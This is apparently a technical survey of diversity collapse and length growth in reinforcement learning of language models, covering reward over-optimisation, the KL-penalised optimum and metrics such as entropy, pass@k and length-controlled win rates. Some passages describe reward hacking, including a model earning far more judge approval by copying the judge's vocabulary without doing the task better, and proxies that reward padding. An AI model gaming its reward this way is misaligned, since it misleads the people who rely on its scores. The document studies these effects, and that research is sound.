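# Diversity collapse and length growth as signs of over-optimisation in reinforcement learning of language models

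## Rewards, rollouts and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring text that the model has produced and then making high-scoring text more likely. Developers apply it after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text from very large collections of writing. They use it to make the model a more helpful assistant or better at solving mathematics and programming problems. As training goes on, the model's answers to the same prompt often become more alike, and a large fall in their variety is called diversity collapse. The answers also tend to get longer, which is called length growth.

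Both changes can mean that the model is earning a higher score without doing the task better, and practitioners widely read them that way. But training against a score that measures the task well can also narrow the answers and change their length, by amounts that can be calculated from the training objective.

### The training loop

Each training step begins with sampling. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, receives a batch of prompts and produces one or more complete outputs for each. Such an output is a rollout. A scoring procedure then gives every rollout a number, the proxy reward. From these numbers the training program computes each rollout's advantage: how much better it scored than a baseline, such as the average for its prompt. The program finally adjusts the model's parameters along an estimate of

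$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout, $A$ its advantage and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less so. The changed policy then samples the next batch. Since the policy generates its own training data, an output that gains probability early also turns up more often later and collects more updates.

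Most of the runs in this literature use one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes GRPO as a variant of PPO and as the dominant method for training against automatic checkers.

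Suppose that one of four rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25, before the standard version of GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The advantage is a single number for the whole rollout, so the step that made an answer right gets the same credit as any padding around it. (GRPO's usual loss also contains a length term, with effects of its own on long answers.)

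### Where the score comes from

The true score is a measure, at least in principle, of what the designers want from the model. Training uses a substitute, usually because the true score is too expensive to obtain or too hard to define. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the common kinds of substitute.

One is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to predict their choices, typically under the Bradley–Terry formula

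$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

If one answer's reward $r$ is one point higher than another's, people should then choose it about 73% of the time. The reward model combines many considerations into one number, and any feature that regularly went with approval in the comparisons, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, can raise that number.

The other common source of reward is an exact checker, a program that applies a fixed test, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the code passes its unit tests. Tone does not affect the result, but the test is narrow, as Wang and colleagues point out. A valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning earn the same reward if both end in the right number. So a reward can be unsound even when an exact checker computes it.

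Many recipes also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the reference model, the frozen model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the policy $\pi$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over outputs that the policy samples. It is zero when the two distributions agree. A policy that always gives one answer, to which the reference model gave a probability of one in ten, has a divergence of $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With the penalty, training maximises

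$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty, on the argument that it is too conservative for training long chains of reasoning.

### Goodhart's law and the measured curve

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, the measure is the proxy reward. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the true score starts to fall while the proxy reward still rises. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, turns this into an operational test with two inequalities, which require that the average proxy reward rises and the average true score falls from one step to the next.

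Gaming, or reward hacking, is different. It means earning proxy reward without doing the intended task, which can happen without any fall in the true score. Wahi gives an example from prompt revision, in which developers change a model's instructions but not its parameters. A revised prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its precision at finding defects, the actual task, did not change, but most people would still call this gaming. A true score may also fall without any identifiable trick, because training neglects some quality that the proxy never measured.

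The measured curve comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking a true score through training takes a large number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimised using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

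The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d),$$

with constants fitted separately for each method. The constants $a$ and $a'$ govern the early gain, $b$ and $b'$ how quickly it wears off. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a'/b'-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then ran the experiment up to 60,000 as a true advance prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, and they warn that it probably fails for very small movements.

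Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data both delayed the decline in gold score. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty made the run settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping early would have done, but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. This last finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

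"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting model than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score. The same distance from the starting model can therefore correspond to different amounts of over-optimisation in different methods. Changes in diversity and length result from the same movement away from the starting model but are coarser measures of it, so they are unlikely to be more reliable for comparing over-optimisation across methods.

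Why does the gold score fall, when it could simply level off? Suppose the proxy is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then selects partly for noise, but each extra point of proxy still brings an expected gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true score, which is always positive. Noise of this kind explains disappointing gains and cannot explain losses. Gao and colleagues put the decline down mainly to outputs drifting away from the data on which the proxy learned. Their illustration happens to be length. If longer answers were always better among the training comparisons, a proxy may reward length without limit, including where extra words have stopped helping. They had seen policies give very long answers where a short one was preferable, in other experiments in the same setting. That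 is an early link between length growth and over-optimisation, though the scaling curves themselves contain only divergence and score.

The experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so it can't capture any difference between the labels people give and what they actually want. But the rise and fall also occurs outside this experiment. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in which training reward keeps climbing while downstream evaluations peak and then decline.

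*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall of the gold score is better established than the exact shape of the curve. Including a length correction in the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

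Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-logarithmic form explained about 95% or more of the variation in peak gold score, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies. They optimised by selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed model, so the law has not yet been tested with a policy that is itself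 being trained.

The true score also does not have to rise before it falls. Wahi computed an exact case with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrated two rare answers, the true score rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. The true score fell from the start when the proxy overrated the most common answer.

### The policy that the penalised objective favours

The objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, and it shows what optimisation does to the spread of answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set it out for language models. Fix a prompt and write the divergence as an average:

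$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

Now let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting gives $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It is the reference model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

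For any two outputs, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive two consequences of KL regularisation. First, the odds of one output over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Second, two outputs that earn the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference model, however small $\beta$ becomes, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common correct answer.

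The formula describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum and the model could represent any distribution. Real runs often stop well before the optimum, and some have no explicit penalty. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) consider the penalised objective a reasonable model of such runs, since training starts at the reference model and the policy typically stays fairly close to it. With these caveats, a smaller $\beta$ can represent harder optimisation.

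### Four answers

In a small example, a prompt has only four possible answers, A to D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The answers are 20, 40, 60 and 120 tokens long, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $\beta=1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.40, 0.82, 1.48 and 2.01, which add up to 4.70, and dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, measures the uncertainty about which answer the model will give.

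| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward | Mean length (tokens) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 44 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 2.08 | 79 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2.69 | 104 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 118 | 0.16 |

Length grows and variety collapses, as in the runs that worry practitioners, but at different rates. By $\beta=1$ the mean length has risen by nearly 80%, while entropy has hardly changed, because probability has moved from one end of the list to the other without yet becoming concentrated.

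Whether any of this is over-optimisation depends on the answers' true scores, which the table doesn't include. If the proxy is right and D is the best answer, every row improves on the one above it. If D is instead padding with a true score of 0, and the proxy is right about the other three answers, the mean true score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, then falls to 0.45 and 0.07. This is a small version of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Lengths and entropies are identical in the two cases because the true score doesn't appear in the formula for $\pi^*$.

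If an exact checker that accepts A and C and rejects B and D replaces the proxy, the rejected answers lose all their probability as $\beta$ approaches zero. A and C earn the same reward, so they keep their odds of two to one and end up with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Dymetman shows that this holds in general: with a reward of 0 or 1, the limit is the reference model conditioned on acceptance. The share of correct answers rises from 60% to 100%, but entropy still halves, from 1.28 to 0.64 nats, and mean length drops from 44 to 33 tokens. If C and D were the correct answers instead, an exact checker would produce the same entropy but a mean length of 80 tokens. In this example, whether mean length rises or falls depends only on which answers are correct.

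An actual policy may well narrow further than 0.64 nats. Without the penalty, a policy that always answers A gets the same reward as one that mixes A and C, so the reward gives no incentive to keep the mixture. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows in an idealised model that the updates can also favour whichever correct answer was more probable at the start. A weak penalty may not preserve the mixture either. Dymetman optimised a toy model over 27 three-token sequences, with a checker that accepted the nine whose first and last tokens matched. The model could see only the preceding token, so it could not reproduce the reference model's distribution over those nine. Under the weakest penalty, it put 99.6% of its probability on a single accepted sequence, with an entropy of 0.04 nats where the ideal distribution had about 2.0. Memorising one accepted sequence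 was easier than matching the whole distribution. Dymetman offers this as a qualitative argument about real language models, not a theorem, but it agrees with Korbak and colleagues' earlier argument that collapse is a separate problem from a wrong reward and would occur even under a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

Entropy can fall under an accurate learned reward, a reward that scores padding too highly, or a checker without faults. Length can rise or fall under a sound reward. So neither falling entropy nor a change in length is enough to show that the reward is faulty.

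## How diversity and length are measured

The four-answer example was small enough to compute its entropy exactly. A real policy can produce more outputs than anyone could list, so researchers draw a sample and compute a statistic from it. Common statistics measure different kinds of variety, and several also depend on the length of the outputs.

### Entropy of tokens and of whole outputs

Policy entropy costs almost nothing to record, because the policy already computes a probability for every possible next token. At position $t$ the entropy is

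$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which compares reasoning models before and after training against exact checkers, averages this over the $T_i$ positions of each output and then over $N$ outputs:

$$\text{TokenEntropy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} H_t^{(i)}.$$

Pooling the tokens of all outputs instead would give long outputs more weight.

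Most tokens in a mathematical solution carry out routine steps such as arithmetic or substitution. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that as a model grows more certain about these steps, average token entropy falls even while the model is still varying its approach. The average can also understate a change that affects few tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tracked a 14-billion-parameter model through training and found that nearly all the change in entropy occurred in tokens whose entropy was high from the start.

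The first token of a solution can strongly affect how varied the output is. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied this token, which is typically "First", "Let" or "To". For one 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth most likely 0.000013. Forcing the model to start with the twentieth instead of the most likely lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 87.7% to 85.4%. Choosing evenly among the top 20 made the outputs markedly more varied, even when the first token was excluded from the measurement. In a 1,000-token solution, however, the first token has only one thousandth of the weight in an average over tokens.

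Sequence entropy is the quantity in the four-answer table, taken over whole outputs $o$. By the chain rule for entropy it equals

$$H_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t} H_t\right],$$

so it is a total where token entropy is an average. Outputs of 1,000 tokens at 0.10 nats per token have a sequence entropy of 100 nats. If training doubles their length and lowers the average to 0.08, sequence entropy rises to 160 nats. One statistic has fallen by a fifth and the other has risen by 60%, and the difference may be nothing more than wording.

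Neither formula takes account of whether the outputs are any good. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, argue that wrong solutions vastly outnumber correct ones, so a policy with high entropy may be spreading its probability over invalid reasoning. Their alternative, effective entropy, includes only the outputs that the checker accepts:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{o} r(o)\,\pi(o)\log\pi(o),\qquad r(o)\in\{0,1\}.$$

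If the policy is correct with probability $p$, effective entropy equals $p\,H_{\text{correct}} - p\log p$, where $H_{\text{correct}}$ is the entropy among correct outputs alone. It can therefore rise with accuracy even if the correct outputs become no more varied. For example, with $H_{\text{correct}}$ fixed at 10 nats, effective entropy rises from 4.4 to 6.3 nats when accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes accuracy with diversity, and they measured the variety of solution methods separately.

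### Comparing words and embeddings

Statistics on the text itself need no access to the model's probabilities. The simplest counts n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the ratios for $n=1$ to 5 into one score and also uses self-BLEU. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures n-gram overlap. Self-BLEU scores each output against all the others as references and averages the results, so a high value means that the outputs are alike. Both statistics count a paraphrase as new and can miss a decisive difference, such as a changed sign, in otherwise identical text.

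Length distorts the distinct n-gram ratio, since words start to repeat as a text goes on. Suppose a writer picks words at random from a vocabulary of $V=1{,}000$. A text of $C$ words will on average contain

$$V\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

different words. That is about 95 for a text of 100 words and 865 for a text of 2,000, so the ratio drops from 0.95 to 0.43 although the writer's habits haven't changed. A run with length growth can thus appear to be losing diversity when it isn't. Expectation-adjusted Distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the score by its expected value for random text of the same length. Real prose is not random, so the correction is approximate.

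An embedding model turns each output into a vector $e_i$ whose direction roughly represents its content. For $m$ outputs, the mean pairwise distance is

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

Embeddings place paraphrases close together, which is an advantage over n-grams. But solutions to the same problem share most of their subject matter, so the distances between them are small, and using a different method may change a solution's embedding less than becoming incoherent does. If the embedding model has an input limit, the comparison leaves out the end of any solution that exceeds it.

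### Clusters of meaning, answers and methods

Semantic entropy groups outputs with the same meaning into clusters and takes the entropy of the cluster shares, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, so ten paraphrases of one answer score zero. The result depends heavily on how "same meaning" is defined. The original version puts two texts in the same cluster only if each entails the other. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) points out that long texts rarely pass this test, because a minor difference makes two similar outputs count as distinct. Length growth can therefore raise semantic entropy without any new ideas. The paper's looser version uses a language model to judge whether two outputs are similar, then merges every chain of similar pairs. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three share a cluster even when A and C have little in common.

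For mathematics problems, outputs with the same final answer can be put in one cluster. The entropy of those clusters, called answer entropy, is easy to compute and needs no judge. It ignores method, so a model that always reaches the correct answer scores zero even if it uses five different methods. Low answer entropy also doesn't guarantee correctness. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers per question before and after training and found that answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the starting model almost never solved. On hard questions, the trained model had often settled on a wrong answer.

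Mode leakage, a simpler related measure, is the average share of samples that differ from the most common answer. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) pair it with mode accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Across models trained to produce progressively longer outputs, they found that mode accuracy kept rising after ordinary accuracy had levelled off or dropped, while mode leakage also rose. The long-output models therefore gave the most common answer less often, even though that answer was more often correct. Neither accuracy nor answer entropy alone would show this.

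Counting distinct solution methods comes closest to what most people mean by diversity in reasoning, but it takes the most work. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses a language model to judge whether two programs rest on the same idea. Fu and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure for mathematics. They removed the final answers from the solutions, embedded the remaining reasoning and clustered it. They chose the distance threshold using pairs of solutions that two annotators had labelled as the same or different strategy. On held-out pairs, 88% of those the procedure matched shared a strategy, and it found 84% of all the pairs that did.

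A more accurate model produces more correct solutions, and a larger set of solutions usually contains more methods. Most comparisons ignore this confound. One study controlled for it when comparing standard GRPO with its own variant, which adds effective entropy to the objective. It kept the 441 problems on which both models had at least eight correct solutions out of 32, and repeatedly drew exactly eight per model. Standard GRPO produced 2.31 methods per problem and the variant produced 2.68. With GRPO, the most common method accounted for 68% of the correct solutions. This matching excludes hard problems, on which at least one model rarely succeeds.

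All these statistics compare outputs for a single prompt, so they would not detect a policy that draws on the same varied set of boilerplate for every prompt. Measuring the mutual information between prompt and reasoning can detect this.

### Pass@k and the spread of rewards

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Running $k$ attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that is now standard. Draw $n\ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

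$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With $n=10$, $c=2$ and $k=5$, there are 252 possible sets, of which 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 78%. Plugging the observed success rate of 20% into $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function and sampling error in $p$ therefore inflates the estimated chance of failure.

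*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the formula. The $n$ answers must be independent draws for the same prompt, and $n$ should be reasonably large relative to $k$. Search procedures that steer each attempt away from previous ones break the independence condition.

Pass@k at large $k$ measures coverage, though people often read it as a measure of diversity. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has the same pass@k whether it knows one correct method or ten. Average pass@k also depends on how success is distributed over problems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gives a hypothetical case with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model has the higher average pass@1, 53% to 13%, but the second has the higher average pass@20, 84% to 67%, because it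 has a realistic chance on every problem.

Guessing also complicates measurement at very large $k$. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts and a 99.97% chance in 8,192, the largest number of attempts that *The Invisible Leash* uses for mathematics. Models don't guess uniformly, but a single success among thousands of samples is still weak evidence of a valid solution.

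GRPO divides its advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within a group, so this number can be recorded without extra computation. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate $p$ within the group, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is a poor measure of diversity. Eight completely different wrong answers have a standard deviation of zero, while eight near-copies have the maximum, 0.5, if a slip makes half of them wrong. The standard deviation also shrinks as the model improves beyond a 50% success rate. With eight rollouts per prompt, the chance that all of them score the same is under 1% at a success rate of 50% and 43% at 90%.

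### How far the measures agree

In ordinary training runs the measures tend to fall together. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO in four settings, which differed in whether the objective rewarded entropy, penalised it or ignored it. They recorded policy entropy and n-gram diversity on AIME problems during training. The Spearman rank correlation between the two averaged 0.88 across the settings. In one setting, entropy rose late in training and n-gram diversity followed a similar path, so the correlation does not come only from both measures declining steadily, which would make even unrelated quantities correlate. The result covers one model and two statistics that are both closely tied to wording.

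*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared a more varied set of statistics on a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained from human preferences. The loss of diversity showed up in EAD, in an embedding measure, and in a new measure of how surprising each answer is given the earlier ones.

Even when two diversity measures change in the same direction, the sizes of the changes are not necessarily comparable. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) regressed the embedding diversity of outputs on entropy per token. The slope was 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for fine-tuned ones, so at the same entropy, outputs can vary in meaning by quite different amounts before and after training.

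The statistics diverge more clearly when training targets diversity. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) applied several methods to the same half-billion-parameter model and measured eight outputs per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. Equation diversity is the number of distinct equations in the outputs divided by the total number of equations. The method called "Unlikely" gives less reward to rollouts to which the policy already assigns high probability, R1-Zero-Div adds an entropy bonus to successful rollouts, and DQO rewards each rollout for its distance from the others in an embedding space.

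| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Equation diversity | EAD | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.080 |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.057 |
| Unlikely | 16.4% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.133 |
| R1-Zero-Div | 5.3% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.202 |
| DQO | 14.7% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.457 |

After GRPO, all three diversity statistics are lower than at the start. After "Unlikely", the outputs are less varied in words and equations but further apart in embedding space. R1-Zero-Div rarely repeats an equation and rarely answers correctly, the kind of worthless variety Fu and colleagues describe.

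Much of this disappears when only correct outputs are measured. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the DQO model's embedding distance fell from 0.44 to 0.05 under this restriction, about the same as the untrained model's, so nearly all its extra variety was in wrong answers. GRPO's loss of diversity remained. Its embedding distance was 31% below the untrained model's across all outputs and 33% below across correct ones. Li and colleagues caution that counting only correct outputs means each model is measured on a somewhat different set of problems.

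Token entropy and entropy over answers can also change in different directions. *The Invisible Leash* reports that answers became more concentrated after training, while token entropy rose in some models and fell in others. A model may therefore become less predictable from word to word and still give fewer distinct answers.

Wang, Xu and colleagues report that token entropy collapsed in a vision-language model while "semantic entropy" stayed high, but they use the second term in an unusual sense. They compiled a list of phrases that guide a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", and calculated the entropy of how often each phrase occurred. Eight identical outputs that each contained 20 such phrases once would score $\log 20$, about 3.0 nats, the same as eight outputs that used those phrases once each in different plans. The statistic also rose with output length, as one would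 expect if longer solutions have room for more kinds of phrase. The experiment is good evidence that average token entropy can fall while planning language stays varied, but not that separate attempts at a problem remained different from one another.

A low correlation with surface statistics sometimes counts in favour of a measure of meaning. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that the correlation between cluster-based semantic entropy and surface statistics varied considerably across three datasets, and argues that a measure of meaning should behave this way. That is reasonable, but noise would also produce low correlations, so the measure still needs to be checked against human judgement.

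### Measuring length

The usual measure of length is the mean number of tokens per output. A few very long outputs can raise the mean, so the median and a high percentile, such as the 90th, help show whether typical answers have grown or only the longest ones.

Every training run also has a maximum output length, which Jin and colleagues set at 4,096 tokens. As outputs grow, more of them are cut off at the limit, so the recorded mean length increasingly understates the growth. The table shows this effect for outputs whose lengths would follow an exponential distribution without the limit.

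| Natural mean | Recorded mean | Recorded median | Recorded 90th percentile | Share cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 983 | 693 | 2,303 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1,742 | 1,386 | 4,096 | 13% |
| 4,000 | 2,563 | 2,773 | 4,096 | 36% |
| 8,000 | 3,206 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 60% |

When the natural mean doubles from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the recorded mean rises by only 25%. The 90th percentile stops rising once a tenth of outputs reach the limit, whereas the median is exact until half of them do. Only the column for the share cut off still shows the growth clearly. Nohara and colleagues chose a limit of about 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of rollouts would exceed it at the start of training, which leaves some room for growth.

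Truncation also affects measured diversity. An output cut off at the length limit usually has no final answer, and *The Invisible Leash* puts all outputs without one in a single cluster. Suppose 32 outputs are spread evenly over eight answers, which gives an answer entropy of 2.08 nats. If half the outputs for each answer are cut off before they state it, the entropy drops to 1.73 nats, even though the policy's preferences among the answers haven't changed.

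Mean length is more informative when reported separately for correct and incorrect answers, because a change in accuracy can shift the overall mean by itself. If correct answers average 1,000 tokens and incorrect ones 3,000, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 70% lowers the overall mean from 2,200 to 1,600 tokens, even though neither group's mean has changed. Comparisons between the two groups are biased by difficulty, since hard problems lead to both longer attempts and more failures. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem avoids this bias. Outputs truncated before a final answer are counted as incorrect, which raises that group's mean length.

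Tokens per correct answer, the mean length divided by accuracy, shows whether longer responses bring a proportionate gain in accuracy. For one 4-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, Nohara and colleagues report 24.7% accuracy at about 6,600 tokens with a length penalty, and 19.5% at over 12,000 without one. That is roughly 27,000 tokens per correct answer with the penalty and more than 61,000 without it. The ratio doesn't account for which problems the model solved, so a model that answers only the easy ones briefly can look efficient.

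Chat answers usually have no exact checker, so evaluators ask a person or another model which of two answers is better. Judges often prefer the longer one, and a length-controlled win rate tries to remove that preference. One way is to fit

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\gamma\,\Delta L)}},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, and then to report the prediction at $\Delta L=0$. Suppose a policy wins 65% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.62, and always answers at the same greater length. If the length term accounts for 0.40 of that, the controlled win rate is about 55%. The correction assumes that length itself has no value. Where the additional text contains something useful, it removes part of a real improvement, and it leaves in place any preference for headings or a confident tone that does not vary with length.

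### Temperature, prompts and sample count

Sampling at temperature $T$ changes each token's probability $p$ to a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so temperatures below 1 favour the most likely tokens. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at $T=1$, the entropy is 0.33 nats at $T=1$ and 0.12 at $T=0.6$. Many evaluations also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 at $T=0.6$, only the more likely token remains and the entropy is zero. Li and colleagues trained at $T=1$ without a threshold and evaluated at $T=0.6$ with a threshold of 0.95, so their evaluation outputs would look less varied than their training rollouts even if the model had not changed.

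Raising the temperature does not reliably undo a collapse. In Kim and No's example, the twentieth opening token still has a probability of only 0.0018 at $T=2$, so a group of eight rollouts would include it about 1.4% of the time. The higher temperature also makes every later step more error-prone. Temperature is also a limited test of diversity measures, because a measure may respond properly to temperature and still fail to detect the loss of a solution method. *PLDiv* (2026) checked four measures against temperature and human judgements on three writing tasks, using five embedding models, and found that on story completion the measures differed in how well they matched the human scores.

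The choice of prompts can change the size of the effect. Jin and colleagues measured how uncertain their mathematics model was about the tokens of the prompts themselves. This uncertainty fell further on AIME problems, which resemble the training data, than on a test of instruction following. Once a model reliably solves a problem with a single correct answer, its answers have almost no entropy, whereas its responses to a request for a story can still vary.

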